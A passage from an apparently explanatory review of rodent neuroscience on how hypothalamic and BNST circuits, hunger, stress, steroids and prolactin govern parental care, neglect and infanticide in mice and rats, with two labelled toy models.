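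But cells with the same markers also take part in behaviour unrelated to infants. Wei and colleagues stimulated MPOA neurons in mice without selecting a cell type, and produced both mounting and pup retrieval in males and females. Jamieson and Kohl report that *Esr1* neurons contribute to mating and to torpor, a state in which small mammals save energy by lowering their body temperature and metabolism. Galanin neurons in the wider preoptic area have a role in sleep. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, fathers that lost galanin neurons were also slower to mount females and spent less time mounting them.

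Calcitonin receptor neurons are also involved in social contact between adults. *Amylin-Calcitonin receptor signaling in the medial preoptic area mediates affiliative social behaviors* found that adult female mice kept apart from their companions first sought contact and later showed depressive-like behaviour, while amylin gene activity in the MPOA disappeared. Reunion activated both the neurons that make amylin and the neurons with the receptor. Some MPOA neurons active during parenting also respond when mice help other adults.

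Jamieson and Kohl therefore offer a second interpretation, at least for galanin neurons. These cells may mainly represent a motivational state, which makes some actions more likely and others less likely depending on the situation. This would help explain why the same neurons affect approach, grooming and aggression. It would also help explain why galanin activity fell when mothers ate or groomed themselves in the recordings by Kohl and colleagues, since an animal cannot do these things and look after a pup at the same time.

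Kohl and colleagues found no rise in galanin neurons' activity while mice crouched over pups or built a nest. That seems to conflict with this view, since a parental state should presumably last through both. Their method may partly explain the result. They compared activity just after each action began with activity a few seconds earlier, so they could easily have missed a steady level that lasted for minutes.

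The evidence for sharing also has a weakness, because two behaviours can depend on neurons with the same marker without using the same neurons. This is especially a problem with *Esr1*, which is present in about half of MPOA neurons. When Wu and colleagues compared individual cells, parenting and mating activated largely different ones. Galanin neurons also responded very little when mice met other adults.

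The MPOA most likely contains some cells that are fairly specialised for care and others that serve several kinds of behaviour. The term "command centre" fits the effects of losing the MPOA reasonably well, but it is a poor description of how the region works, because no one has found a single command that produces the full sequence of care. Jamieson and Kohl suggest recording from the same neurons over long periods while animals parent, mate and fight, which would show how many cells are shared.

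### When the circuit starts to work

Young mice can care for pups long before they can have their own. The preprint *Overnight circuit remodelling drives juvenile alloparental care* (Jamieson et al., 2025) found that this ability appears abruptly between days 14 and 15 after birth. The change did not depend on earlier social experience or ovarian hormones.

The change coincided with the first responses to pups in the galanin neurons of the medial preoptic area (MPOA). According to the review by Jamieson and Kohl, microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, drive the change by pruning the connections that galanin neurons receive. This turns an immature network into one that resembles the adult form and allows care.

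Mice therefore don't need experience to have a working circuit for care, although experience can improve how they use it. The circuit also changes later, such as when hormones remodel galanin neurons during pregnancy. Juveniles of both sexes look after younger pups. After puberty, virgin females often still do, but virgin males typically attack pups. In both sexes, cells in the BNST oppose the caregiving cells of the MPOA.

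## Why do the same animals sometimes neglect or kill infants?

Infanticide is common in rodents. The review *Killing behaviors in rodents* lists 43 species in which adults kill pups that are not their own. Males do so in 31 of these and females in 30. In several species, including the prairie vole and the Mongolian gerbil, females kill more often than males. In the wild, infanticide can be the main cause of death among young rodents.

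Biologists at first took this behaviour for a pathology. Sarah Hrdy's studies of langur monkeys in the 1970s suggested instead that infanticide could help the killer to reproduce (Autry, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*). A male that kills another male's infants may benefit because the mother can conceive again sooner, his own offspring will face less competition, and he avoids caring for unrelated young. For a female, the benefit depends more on conditions. When food is short or predators are close, she may raise more young over her lifetime if she gives up one litter and saves her resources for the next.

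These accounts explain why selection might favour infanticide in some conditions. They also imply that something must prevent it in others, because a parent that kills its own healthy litter loses everything it has invested in it. The brain therefore needs a way to choose between care and attack.

### Two groups of cells that inhibit each other

Mei, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice*, looked for regions connected to the MPOA that work against care. They found three, each driving a different negative behaviour towards pups. In one of these, the principal nucleus of the BNST, cells with oestrogen receptor alpha (*Esr1*) were active when females killed pups, and the researchers found these cells both necessary and sufficient for infanticide.

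In the MPOA, by contrast, *Esr1* cells promote care, so the same marker identifies cells with opposite effects on pups.

The review *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* reports that when Mei and colleagues activated the BNST cells with light, females that had not been infanticidal attacked pups, and lactating females stopped caring for them. Maternal behaviour returned to normal once the light went off.

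The two groups of *Esr1* cells inhibit each other. When a female becomes a mother, the excitability of the two groups changes in opposite directions, which shifts the balance towards care. Mei's later study (2026), which Jamieson and Kohl review, found the same mutual inhibition in male mice.

Consistent with this, Tsuneoka et al. (2015) had found that activating the central MPOA made virgin male mice less likely to kill pups. Damaging the rhomboid nucleus, another part of the BNST, also reduces infanticide in virgin males.

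Maternal care also depends on the BNST, so it would be wrong to call the whole region an attack centre. Damaging it impairs pup retrieval in rat mothers, and temporarily inactivating it in ewes disrupts both the start and the continuation of maternal care. The region probably contains separate groups of cells, some of which pass on information needed for care. Dayu Lin, the senior researcher on the 2023 study, cautions through NYU Langone that the BNST and MPOA may not play the same roles in humans.

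### A small model of the switch

A simple model shows why mutual inhibition can produce a switch. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from measurements in any animal. Let *c* be the activity of the care cells and *a* the activity of the attack cells. Each group receives an input, *Ic* or *Ia*, that depends on the pup's cues and the adult's state. Each also loses two units of activity for every unit of activity in the other group, and neither can fall below zero:

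*c* = max(0, *Ic* − 2*a*)

*a* = max(0, *Ia* − 2*c*)

Suppose *Ic* is 1 and *Ia* is 0.8. If the animal is already caring for the pup, *c* is 1. The attack cells then receive 0.8 − 2, which is below zero, so they stay silent. If the animal is already attacking, *a* is 0.8, and the care cells receive 1 − 1.6, so they stay silent. Both states are stable with the same inputs, and which one the animal is in depends on its recent history.

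The equations also have a mixed solution, with *c* at 0.2 and *a* at 0.4, but it is unstable. If care activity rises slightly to 0.25, attack activity falls to 0.3, which lets care rise to 0.4 and silences the attack cells. A small drop in care activity leads to attack instead. The instability depends on strong inhibition. If each group lost only half a unit for every unit of activity in the other, *c* would settle at 0.8 and *a* at 0.4, and the animal would be partly inclined to do both.

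A slightly stronger care input will not stop an animal from attacking. While *a* is 0.8, the care cells stay silent until *Ic* exceeds 1.6. After the animal switches to care, the attack cells stay silent until *Ic* drops below 0.4. Reducing the attack input can also stop the attacks. With *Ic* at 1, the attack state disappears once *Ia* falls below 0.5.

That last case may describe the lactating females in the light experiment. If motherhood had lowered *Ia* to 0.4, a strong artificial input could still make a mother attack, but she would return to care when the light went off. With *Ia* at 0.8, the same input could leave an animal attacking even after the light went off.

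If the pup is removed and both inputs fall to zero, both groups of cells become inactive and the model retains nothing of the animal's history. Mutual inhibition can therefore help to explain why an animal persists in one behaviour during an encounter, but behavioural shifts that last for weeks, such as those that follow mating, require lasting changes in the cells or their connections.

### Neurons that cause neglect

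An adult that does not care for a pup may also ignore it. Autry and colleagues compared c-Fos, a marker of neural activity, in virgin male mice that had attacked pups and in parents that had cared for them, and found cells that can cause this neglect. The clearest difference was in the perifornical area of the hypothalamus, where about 55% of the cells active after an attack made urocortin-3, a signalling molecule.

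These urocortin-3 neurons did not respond significantly when mice fought other adults, hunted prey, ate or experienced acute stress, so they seem to have a fairly specific role in negative responses to infants.

The researchers then used light to silence the neurons in eight virgin males that attacked pups. Fewer of the males attacked, and those that did took longer to start. The effect was still present in a test within the next 24 hours, when the light was off. But the males did not begin to care for the pups, so stopping an attack is not enough to start care. They also still fought adult intruders.

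In virgin females, activating the same neurons mainly caused neglect. When a drug activated these neurons in eleven females, they retrieved 18% of pups, while ten controls retrieved 70%. The eleven females also spent less time in the nest and did less nest building. They investigated pups as much as the controls did, so they were probably not avoiding the pups. Only a few attacked.

Autry and colleagues next used light to stimulate the neurons' connections to three separate targets, in about ten virgin females for each:

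| Target | Effect on behaviour towards pups |
|---|---|
| Ventromedial hypothalamus | Shorter investigation and less retrieval; no attacks |
| Lateral septum | Less retrieval and grooming; rough handling or biting in 30% of females; 2 of 10 tried to escape |
| Amygdalohippocampal area | Less care overall; biting or aggressive carrying in 55% of females |

The connections to the amygdalohippocampal area were also the strongest in recordings from brain slices, which may help explain why they had the most severe effect. But the three effects may not be completely separate. In tracing experiments, 50–60% of the urocortin-3 neurons connected to both of any two targets tested, so stimulating a fibre in one target can send a signal back along the cell and out to another.

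The caregiving cells could restrain these neurons. The MPOA is one of the neurons' two largest sources of input, and about half of the MPOA cells that connect to them make galanin. Most galanin neurons are inhibitory, so caring for a pup probably suppresses an adult's tendency to neglect it.

Serotonin also seems to hold back care in virgins. *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior* tested female mice in which the serotonin neurons that connect to the BNST could no longer make serotonin. As virgins, these females sniffed and groomed pups more than controls did. They did not retrieve more pups, but they dragged nesting material across the cage and built a new nest around the pups. Active suppression, rather than a lack of interest in pups, must therefore cause at least some of the indifference of ordinary virgins.

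### How males stop attacking

Akst writes in *The Infanticidal-to-Paternal Switch* that adult male mice will often kill pups unless they mated about three weeks earlier, which is roughly the length of a mouse pregnancy. Autry and colleagues cite Frederick vom Saal's 1985 work as evidence that males usually become parental around the time their young are due. A male mouse has no sure way to tell which pups are his, and Kohl suggests that the delay between mating and becoming parental helps him spare pups that are likely to be his own.

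The rule is imprecise, because a male that has made the switch will also care for pups fathered by other males. This may have little effect on his reproductive success if most of the pups he meets at that time are his.

In the common laboratory strain C57BL/6, a male generally has to both mate with a female and live with her during the pregnancy before he stops attacking pups. Researchers tested the two conditions separately, giving males pups on four consecutive days. Virgin males that had lived with a pregnant female kept attacking throughout. Most males that had mated but had not stayed with the female attacked on the first day, although some began to care for pups over the following days.

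Recordings from slices of the males' brains suggest that the change involves input to the central MPOA from the medial amygdala, which carries vomeronasal signals. In virgin males, this input was mainly inhibitory in 10 of 12 MPOA cells. It was mainly inhibitory in only 3 of 14 cells from males that had mated and lived with their pregnant partner, even though these males had not yet met any pups. Most of the recorded MPOA cells made galanin.

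Silencing these connections with light made males less likely to attack, so the loss of inhibition probably contributes to the switch. The inhibition did not decrease in males that mated but did not live with the female, or in males that lived with a pregnant female but did not mate. So the males that gradually became parental after mating alone must have changed in some other way, perhaps through repeated contact with pups.

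A second change came after fathers had spent time with pups, when cells in the rhomboid nucleus of the BNST, which promotes infanticide, received more inhibition. In the model, living with a pregnant partner would first raise the input to care, and contact with pups would then lower the input to attack.

Males can still kill pups after the switch. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* reports that activating the neurons that run from the amygdalohippocampal area to the MPOA made both mouse fathers and expectant fathers more likely to attack pups. Expectant fathers' attacks normally decline as the birth approaches.

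This pathway does not easily fit a simple account of the MPOA, because its neurons excite their targets there and yet cause attacks. They may act on MPOA cells that inhibit the caregiving ones, or the MPOA may contain cells that take part in attack. The signals that start the process are also uncertain. *Flipping the parental switch* notes that hormonal changes accompany the switch in male mammals, but that researchers have struggled to show that these changes cause it.

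### Hunger

Virgin female laboratory mice usually ignore pups or care for them, but a few hours without food can make them attack. In *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (2025), Cao, Ammari and colleagues put two pups in each female's home cage for 15 minutes, both before and after six hours without food. About 60% of the hungry females attacked. Females that had cared for pups in the first test were as likely to attack as those that had ignored them. Restoring food reduced the attacks.

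Hungry females did not attack adult intruders more often or show more anxiety in standard tests. They also did not seem to regard the pups as food. Hunger activates AgRP neurons, which are in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus and are named after a peptide they make. The sight or smell of food normally makes these neurons less active within seconds, but investigating a pup made them more active.

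Cao and colleagues stimulated the connection from AgRP neurons to the MPOA in five well-fed females for 30 minutes before they met pups, and all five attacked. Neither 15 minutes of stimulation nor stimulation during the encounter had any effect. A slow chemical signal therefore seemed more likely than a fast one, and the best candidate was neuropeptide Y, which AgRP neurons also release. Reducing neuropeptide Y in this connection delayed the attacks but did not prevent them.

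Hormones help to explain why only some hungry females attacked. The proportion ranged from 32% to 70% across the oestrous cycle, the four- to five-day reproductive cycle of female rodents. It followed the ratio of progesterone to oestradiol, rather than the level of either hormone. The relationship was weak (R² of 0.07), but experiments that removed the hormone receptors from the MPOA gave it much better support:

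| Receptor removed from the MPOA | Females expected to attack when hungry | Females that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor alpha | 40% | 100% |
| Progesterone receptor | 53% | 23% |

The expected figures account for each female's stage in the cycle. None of these females attacked before they were hungry, so losing a receptor changed the effect of hunger but did not cause attacks without it.

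Both influences act on HCN channels, pores in the cell membrane that help MPOA neurons stay active. The neurons have many of these channels when the ratio of progesterone to oestradiol is low, and fewer when it is high. Neuropeptide Y inhibits the channels. A neuron with many channels can keep firing when some are inhibited, but a neuron with few may stop. Blocking the channels in the MPOA with a drug also made well-fed females attack pups.

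Cao and colleagues used miniature microscopes to follow individual MPOA neurons in living animals, and found that some became more active during attacks and others less. Earlier recordings had suggested that the MPOA is largely silent during attacks, but they measured the combined activity of many cells, in which these changes nearly cancel out. The overall pattern indicated an aggressive state that continued between attacks. Baseline activity fell further with each attack, and the size of the fall predicted how soon the next attack came.

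This result fits the idea that an attacking animal tends to stay in that state. But many of the neurons that changed their activity during attacks also responded when the female groomed a pup, so the result does not fit a strict division in which the MPOA produces care and the BNST produces attacks.

According to Jamieson and Kohl, Alcantara and colleagues (2025) found that AgRP neurons also act on the MPOA to weaken care. Jamieson and Kohl attribute this inhibition to both neuropeptide Y and GABA, the brain's main fast inhibitory transmitter. Cao and colleagues found little sign of direct GABA connections between AgRP neurons and the MPOA, so GABA's importance is unsettled. Care can also inhibit feeding. In mice, the presence of pups can reduce how much a hungry adult eats, and activating excitatory neurons in the MPOA suppresses feeding.

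Hunger-induced attacks may be useful when food is scarce, but this experiment is weak evidence for that explanation. The females were virgins, so the results do not show that a hungry mother would kill her own litter.

### Stress and crowding

Stressed female rats and mice retrieve, groom and nurse pups less, and severe stress can lead them to attack pups. One of the chemicals responsible is corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH), which starts the body's hormonal stress response and also acts within the brain. When researchers injected CRH into the brains of virgin female rats made maternal by hormone treatment, the rats retrieved and groomed pups less, and at higher doses some killed them.

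CRH impairs retrieval and especially nursing when it acts in the MPOA, and causes neglect when it acts in the front upper part of the BNST.

CRH neurons in the PVN also connect to the urocortin-3 neurons that promote neglect, so stress could act through them. However, when Autry and colleagues restrained mice to cause acute stress, c-Fos did not increase in the urocortin-3 neurons. The connection may matter only during longer stress, or when the animal also meets a pup.

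Crowding can reduce care over a longer period. *Agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour* (2026) studied African striped mice, whose males naturally help raise young. Males that lived alone after weaning were more caring towards pups that were not their own, while males from crowded groups were more likely to kill them. The caring males also had more activity in the MPOA when they met a pup.

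The difference was associated with Agouti, a signalling protein related to the peptide AgRP neurons are named after. Group housing increased Agouti gene activity in MPOA neurons, and males with higher activity gave pups less care. Artificially increasing it in males that had tolerated pups made them less caring and more infanticidal.

Agouti did not respond to food supply or hunger. Crowding and hunger can therefore both reduce care through the MPOA, but they use different signals. Hunger acts within hours, while Agouti seems to reflect a male's living conditions over a much longer period. One of the researchers, quoted in Neuroscience News, says that neither pregnancy nor parenthood causes the change in these males, since bachelors show it too.

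### What experience with pups protects against

Prior contact with pups blocks or weakens several of these effects. Going without food no longer makes virgin female mice attack pups if they have had repeated contact with them. In female rats, earlier experience with pups prevents CRH from causing infanticide and makes its other effects on care weaker and shorter.

Autry and colleagues ran into the same problem when they designed their light experiment. Virgin females whose first session was with the light off began to care for pups, and stimulating their urocortin-3 neurons in later sessions did not stop them, so the researchers had to start every experiment with the light on. In small pilot tests, stimulating the neurons in mothers and silencing them in fathers also had no visible effect.

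Parenthood itself makes care somewhat harder to disrupt. Rodent mothers keep caring for their young even when they are stressed around the time of birth or treated with the stress hormone corticosterone. But fasting can still reduce maternal care in mice, partly through neuropeptide Y in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a source of serotonin in the brainstem. Strong artificial activation of the BNST can also override care in a lactating female.

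Experience therefore seems to prevent attacks more reliably than it prevents neglect. It may prevent attacks by strengthening the input to the care circuits, weakening the input to the attack circuits, or both. In female mice, repeated contact with pups weakens connections associated with aversion, including one from the central amygdala to the locus coeruleus, a brainstem centre for arousal. Nobody has yet shown whether that change stops a hungry female from attacking.

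## How do prolactin and the steroid hormones prepare a parent?

Repeated contact with pups makes care more reliable, but a first-time mother has to look after her litter before she has had much practice. Hormones prepare her during pregnancy. The most important are the steroids progesterone and oestradiol, and prolactin, the pituitary hormone that drives milk production.

The effects of these hormones on behaviour depend on which brain cells have receptors for them. Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023), in *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, surveyed the mouse hypothalamus and found that cells with receptors for both steroids were most concentrated in parts of the MPOA. The prolactin receptor was also common there.

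### From conception to lactation

In mice, prolactin rises early in pregnancy. The placenta then makes related hormones, placental lactogens, which become the main stimulus for the prolactin receptor. Progesterone and oestradiol rise sharply as pregnancy continues. *Transcriptome Sequencing in the Preoptic Region of Rat Dams* reports that in rats, progesterone falls just before birth while oestrogen rises.

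| Stage in rodents | Progesterone | Oestradiol | Hormones acting on the prolactin receptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pregnancy | Starts to rise | Starts to rise | Prolactin |
| Later pregnancy | High | Rising | Mainly placental lactogens |
| Around birth | Falls | Peaks, then falls once the placenta is out | Prolactin rises again |
| Lactation | Low | Low | Prolactin stays high |

*Maternal aggression driven by the transient mobilisation of a dormant hormone-sensitive circuit* reports ten times as much prolactin in the blood of lactating mice as in virgin females. The pups help to keep it high by suckling. *Secretion and Function of Pituitary Prolactin in Evolutionary Perspective* explains that each bout of suckling releases prolactin, which keeps the mammary glands making milk for the next one.

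Oestradiol stays low because the hypothalamus stops releasing the hormone that stimulates the ovaries, according to Leff-Gelman, Pellón-Díaz and colleagues (2025) in *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood*. Rat mothers still keep caring for their pups, so the steroids help to start maternal care but are not needed to maintain it. Continued care seems to depend more on signals from the pups.

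### Why the order of the hormones matters

Early experiments showed that something in a mother's blood could cause maternal care. When researchers transfused blood plasma from lactating rats into virgin females, the virgins began to behave maternally. Researchers later gave individual hormones to rats without ovaries, so that the animals' own steroids would not affect the result.

In the experiments Jamieson and Kohl summarise, oestradiol shortened the time before rats retrieved and cared for pups, while progesterone alone did not. But after 4 to 10 days of progesterone, a lower dose of oestradiol was enough, and the response was stronger. In mice, oestradiol produced maternal behaviour within hours of progesterone being withdrawn. If the oestradiol continued long after the withdrawal, it impaired retrieval and nest building.

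The same amount of oestradiol can help or hinder care, depending on the animal's earlier hormone exposure and how long the oestradiol lasts. Recent exposure to progesterone changes how much oestradiol the animal needs. One proposed explanation is that long exposure to progesterone alters how MPOA neurons package their DNA, so that oestradiol can later switch on more genes, but the details are still uncertain.

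The timing may also explain an apparent conflict with the hunger experiments by Cao and colleagues, in which hungry virgin mice were more likely to attack pups when progesterone was high relative to oestradiol. Progesterone may work against care in the short term but prepare the brain for it over a longer period.

Birth is not essential for this preparation. Rats that have a caesarean in mid or late pregnancy still respond more maternally to pups, and the effect lasts for weeks. However, Jamieson and Kohl cite newer work in which caesarean delivery delayed pup retrieval and reduced grooming. Giving the mothers oxytocin partly reversed these changes, so events at birth probably add to the effects of pregnancy.

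### How pregnancy changes care in mice

Ammari and colleagues tested how ten female mice responded to pups at regular intervals before, during and after pregnancy. As virgins, the mice took an average of about eight minutes to retrieve a pup. On day 18 of pregnancy, shortly before birth, every female retrieved, and the average time fell to 40 seconds. The order of their actions also changed. Virgins repeatedly sniffed pups, groomed them and entered the nest, whereas pregnant females retrieved the pups, then crouched over them, built the nest and groomed them.

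Practice could have caused some of this improvement, so the study also included other groups. Nine females met pups only twice, once as virgins and once on day 18, and improved in much the same way. Ten females without ovaries met pups repeatedly but did not show the same gains in retrieval, crouching and time in the nest. Even females that had never met a pup before day 18 showed the increase. Pregnancy hormones are therefore the most likely cause.

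Most of the changes were still present on day 50, about a month after birth, when hormone levels had returned to normal. By then the females had also been mothers, and that experience may have helped preserve the changes.

The researchers next deleted either oestrogen receptor alpha or the progesterone receptor from the MPOA. Neither deletion changed how virgins treated pups, but each completely blocked the increases in retrieval, crouching and time in the nest during pregnancy. Deleting either receptor from galanin neurons alone had the same effect, although these make up only about a fifth of MPOA neurons. The females still approached pups as quickly as before.

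Care remained impaired after the females gave birth, so the hormonal changes of birth could not make up for the missing preparation. The groups were small (5 to 13 mice each), but deleting two different receptors from two sets of cells gave the same result.

### Quieter neurons that respond more strongly

Ammari and colleagues recorded from galanin neurons in brain slices to see how the steroids had affected them. They found two kinds of change, each of which depended on a different receptor.

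| Change in galanin neurons by late pregnancy | Receptor it depends on | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Less firing at rest, with more silent cells | Oestrogen receptor alpha | Still present soon after birth, gone by day 50 |
| Greater excitability | Oestrogen receptor alpha | Gone soon after birth |
| More dendritic spines and excitatory inputs | Progesterone receptor | Still present on day 50 |

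During pregnancy, these neurons become both quieter and more excitable. They appear to be quieter because potassium channels hold them further below their firing threshold, since a toxin that blocks these channels abolished the silencing. They are also less likely to enter depolarisation block, in which a neuron is stimulated so strongly that it stops firing, so they can keep responding to strong inputs that would have stopped them firing before pregnancy.

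Dendritic spines are small outgrowths where a neuron receives many of its excitatory inputs. More spines and more inputs let other cells influence the galanin neurons more strongly. MPOA neurons that do not make galanin did not change in the same way.

The researchers then used miniature microscopes to follow galanin neurons in five living females. In late pregnancy, fewer of the neurons were active at rest, and a smaller share responded during retrieval and grooming. But the neurons responded sooner when a female sniffed a pup. Their activity also distinguished pups better from other things, including an adult intruder, a screw and a dummy pup, and this improvement lasted until day 50. The late-pregnancy comparison used only 35 cells from three mice, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

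A simple equation shows how these changes could work together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *I* be the input to a neuron, *w* the strength of its connections, *θ* the threshold it must pass, and *g* its gain, which is how much its firing changes for a given change in input. Its firing rate is then:

*f* = max(0, *g*(*wI* − *θ*))

Suppose the input is 1 at rest, 3 for an object and 5 for a pup. In a virgin, with *g* and *w* at 1 and *θ* at 0, the neuron fires at rates of 1, 3 and 5. Suppose that in late pregnancy oestradiol raises *θ* to 3 and *g* to 2, while progesterone raises *w* to 1.5. The rates become 0, 3 and 9. The neuron is silent at rest, responds more strongly to a pup, and shows a larger difference between its responses to the pup and the object.

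After birth, *g* and *θ* return to their old values but *w* stays at 1.5. The rate is then 4.5 for an object and 7.5 for a pup, the same ratio as in the virgin. Strengthening all the connections equally would therefore not explain why the neurons stayed selective for pups. If only the connections carrying signals from pups had grown stronger, the rates would be 3 and 7.5, and the selectivity would last.

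This fits Ammari and colleagues' suggestion that the new inputs come from distant areas carrying sensory information about pups. They did not identify the source of the inputs, so the idea still needs a direct test.

### Prolactin in the brain

Prolactin's role in milk production makes its effects on behaviour harder to study, because a mother without milk may lose her litter even if she is willing to care for it. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying virgins or by changing prolactin's action only in the brain.

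Prolactin infused into the brain led virgin female rats to retrieve pups at doses that had no effect elsewhere in the body. *The Prolactin Family of Hormones as Regulators of Maternal Mood and Behavior* reports that an even lower dose worked when delivered directly to the MPOA. Placental lactogen had a similar effect there, and a drug that blocked the prolactin receptor delayed the start of care.

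Lucas and colleagues (1998) studied mice with a mutation in the prolactin receptor gene. Virgin females with no working copy of the gene were severely impaired at retrieving pups and crouching over them. So were mothers with one working copy. The researchers could not test mothers with no working copy, because rodents cannot maintain a pregnancy unless prolactin acts on the ovary. The mutation affected the whole body from conception, so the experiment could not show where or when prolactin mattered.

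Rosie Brown and colleagues (2017) deleted the prolactin receptor from the MPOA of adult female mice. The mice became pregnant and gave birth normally but abandoned their litters about 24 hours later, according to Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Otago study links hormone to maternal nurturing trait*. Jamieson and Kohl report that the mice still lactated, so a lack of milk is unlikely to explain the abandonment.

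Removing the prolactin receptor only from cells that use GABA, or only from those that use the excitatory transmitter glutamate, had subtle effects on maternal care. Apparently the remaining prolactin-sensitive cells can compensate for a partial loss of the receptor, but not for its loss throughout the MPOA.

The same research group repeated the abandonment result in *A reduction in voluntary physical activity in early pregnancy in mice*. They also found that normal mice ran less on a wheel in the first three days of pregnancy, but mice without prolactin receptors in the MPOA did not reduce their running. Prolactin therefore acts on the MPOA almost from the start of pregnancy.

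Prolactin may affect care partly through the pathway from the MPOA to the VTA, a source of reward signals. *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice* (2026) identified prolactin-sensitive cells in this pathway that are active when mothers interact with pups. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Study Identifies a Brain Pathway That Drives Maternal Reward and Bonding* (2026), activating the pathway made virgin mice behave like new mothers, and blocking it prevented the usual rise in mothers' interest in pups.

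This effect is stronger than the one Kohl and colleagues saw when they stimulated galanin neurons' output to the VTA. Some of the cells that respond to prolactin do not make galanin, which could explain the difference.

### Making neurons sensitive to oxytocin

Prolactin can also change how neurons respond to another hormone, oxytocin. Logeman and colleagues found this in the neurons of the anteroventral periventricular nucleus, near the MPOA, that respond to pups only in mothers. In these cells, 81 genes differed in activity between groups of mice, and 75 of them had changed specifically in mothers. One was the gene for the oxytocin receptor, which was active in mothers' cells but almost undetectable in those of virgin females.

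Logeman and colleagues propose the following sequence:

1. High prolactin in a lactating mother activates prolactin receptors on these neurons.
2. The receptors activate STAT5b, a protein that enters the cell nucleus and changes which genes are active.
3. The neurons make oxytocin receptors.
4. Oxytocin released during contact with pups excites the neurons, which then activate caregiving cells in the MPOA.

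A drug that activates oxytocin receptors greatly increased activity in brain slices from mothers, but not in slices from virgin females. In living virgins, artificially activating the neurons raised the share of certain MPOA galanin neurons containing c-Fos RNA from 13% to 46%.

Deleting either the prolactin receptor or the oxytocin receptor from excitatory cells in the region made mothers slower to retrieve pups but did not change grooming, crouching or nest building. In the opposite experiment, ten virgin females given an always-active form of the prolactin receptor retrieved pups and began building nests sooner than ten controls, and spent longer crouching.

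The link between prolactin and the oxytocin receptor gene is less certain. The main evidence is that DNA near the gene contains sites where STAT5b can bind, and that these sites are most accessible in mothers. The deletions also affected other excitatory cells in the region. Even so, the results plausibly explain how one hormone could prepare a cell to respond to another.

### Androgens and attacks on pups

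Logeman and colleagues found that androgens, which include testosterone, affect a different set of cells, MPOA neurons that make both galanin and the calcitonin receptor. These neurons are active when mothers, fathers and virgin females care for pups. Male mice have more than 100 times as much androgen as females, and many of the sex differences in these neurons' gene activity appeared to depend on the androgen receptor.

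When researchers deleted this receptor from the MPOA galanin neurons of eight adult virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and groomed them more, but did not crouch over pups or build nests any more than controls did. An always-active form of the receptor had roughly the opposite effect in virgin females, reducing the number that retrieved pups.

Androgens therefore seem to restrain caregiving cells in virgin males and make attacks on pups more likely. But androgens do not easily explain why males start caring for pups after mating, because gene activity in these cells was very similar in virgin males and fathers. A change in the signals reaching the cells, such as the weaker vomeronasal response to pups, is a more likely explanation.

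In mothers, the same neurons could take nearly twice as much electrical current as in other mice before entering depolarisation block. Ammari and colleagues also found that galanin neurons were more excitable in late pregnancy, but this change disappeared soon after birth. Logeman and colleagues studied a subset of these neurons, which may keep the change for longer.

### Why male mice and male rats differ

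Prolactin also affects care by males. In *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation*, Stagkourakis and colleagues traced the difference between caring mouse fathers and uninterested rat fathers to a group of dopamine neurons in the arcuate nucleus. Dopamine from these neurons travels to the pituitary and inhibits prolactin release.

In male rats, the neurons are electrically connected and fire together in a slow rhythm of about 0.17 cycles per second. In male mice, they are not electrically connected, and their rhythm is faster, about 0.45 cycles per second. The slower rhythm releases more dopamine. When researchers drove mouse neurons at 0.2 cycles per second, dopamine stayed high, but at 0.4 it peaked and quickly fell, probably because the cells could not replace the dopamine fast enough.

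Less dopamine reached the pituitary in male mice than in male rats, and the mice had more than four times as much prolactin in their blood. But within each species, virgins and fathers had similar levels. Prolactin may help explain why mice make better fathers than rats, but a lasting rise in prolactin cannot explain why a male mouse stops attacking pups and starts caring for them.

The researchers then changed prolactin or its action directly:

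| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Prolactin injected into rat fathers | More crouching, grooming and time near pups; no clear increase in retrieval |
| Prolactin injected into virgin male rats | No care |
| Prolactin receptor deleted from the MPOA of mouse fathers | Less retrieval, crouching and grooming |
| Rat-like rhythm imposed on mouse fathers | Prolactin fell to about a third of the control level; retrieval was impaired |
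| Prolactin raised above normal in mouse fathers | No further increase in care |

The injection raised prolactin in rats about 165-fold, to a level typical of a lactating mother. The result shows that a rat father's brain can respond to the hormone, but not that he would care for pups if given only as much prolactin as a mouse father has. The failure in virgin rats suggests that sexual experience must first change something else.

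In mouse fathers, lowering prolactin impaired care, but raising it did not improve it. Prolactin therefore looks more like a minimum requirement in these fathers than the gain control that Stagkourakis and colleagues describe.

### Is the surge at mating responsible?

Male mice have a brief surge of prolactin when they mate, and about two weeks later they start caring for pups. In *Mating-induced prolactin surge is not required for subsequent neurogenesis in male mice*, Smiley, Phillipps and colleagues (2023) examined whether the surge might start this change by promoting the growth of new neurons. They found that the new neurons did not depend on the surge.

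The same laboratory also tested paternal behaviour. Blocking prolactin release at mating had no effect on later care. Blocking it when fathers met pups stopped them from retrieving the pups, and giving them prolactin restored retrieval. Fathers therefore seem to need ordinary levels of prolactin while caring for pups, rather than a surge weeks earlier.

Pregnancy hormones change MPOA galanin neurons over days, but prolactin can also act quickly enough to adjust these neurons during an encounter with a pup. When Stagkourakis and colleagues applied prolactin to slices of male mouse brain, it directly excited 11 of 13 MPOA galanin neurons, partly by closing potassium channels.

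Mothers may be less vulnerable than fathers to a partial loss of prolactin's action. When the Otago researchers deleted the prolactin receptor from a broad class of forebrain neurons marked by the gene *Camk2a*, none of the fathers with the deletion completed the retrieval test. *Prolactin-mediates a lactation-induced suppression of arcuate kisspeptin neuronal activity* reports that the same type of deletion in females left about half of the receptor activity in the MPOA, and that most mothers behaved normally. A lactating mother's much higher prolactin could compensate for having fewer receptors, though sex differences in where the receptor was lost might also contribute.

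### Females that care without pregnancy

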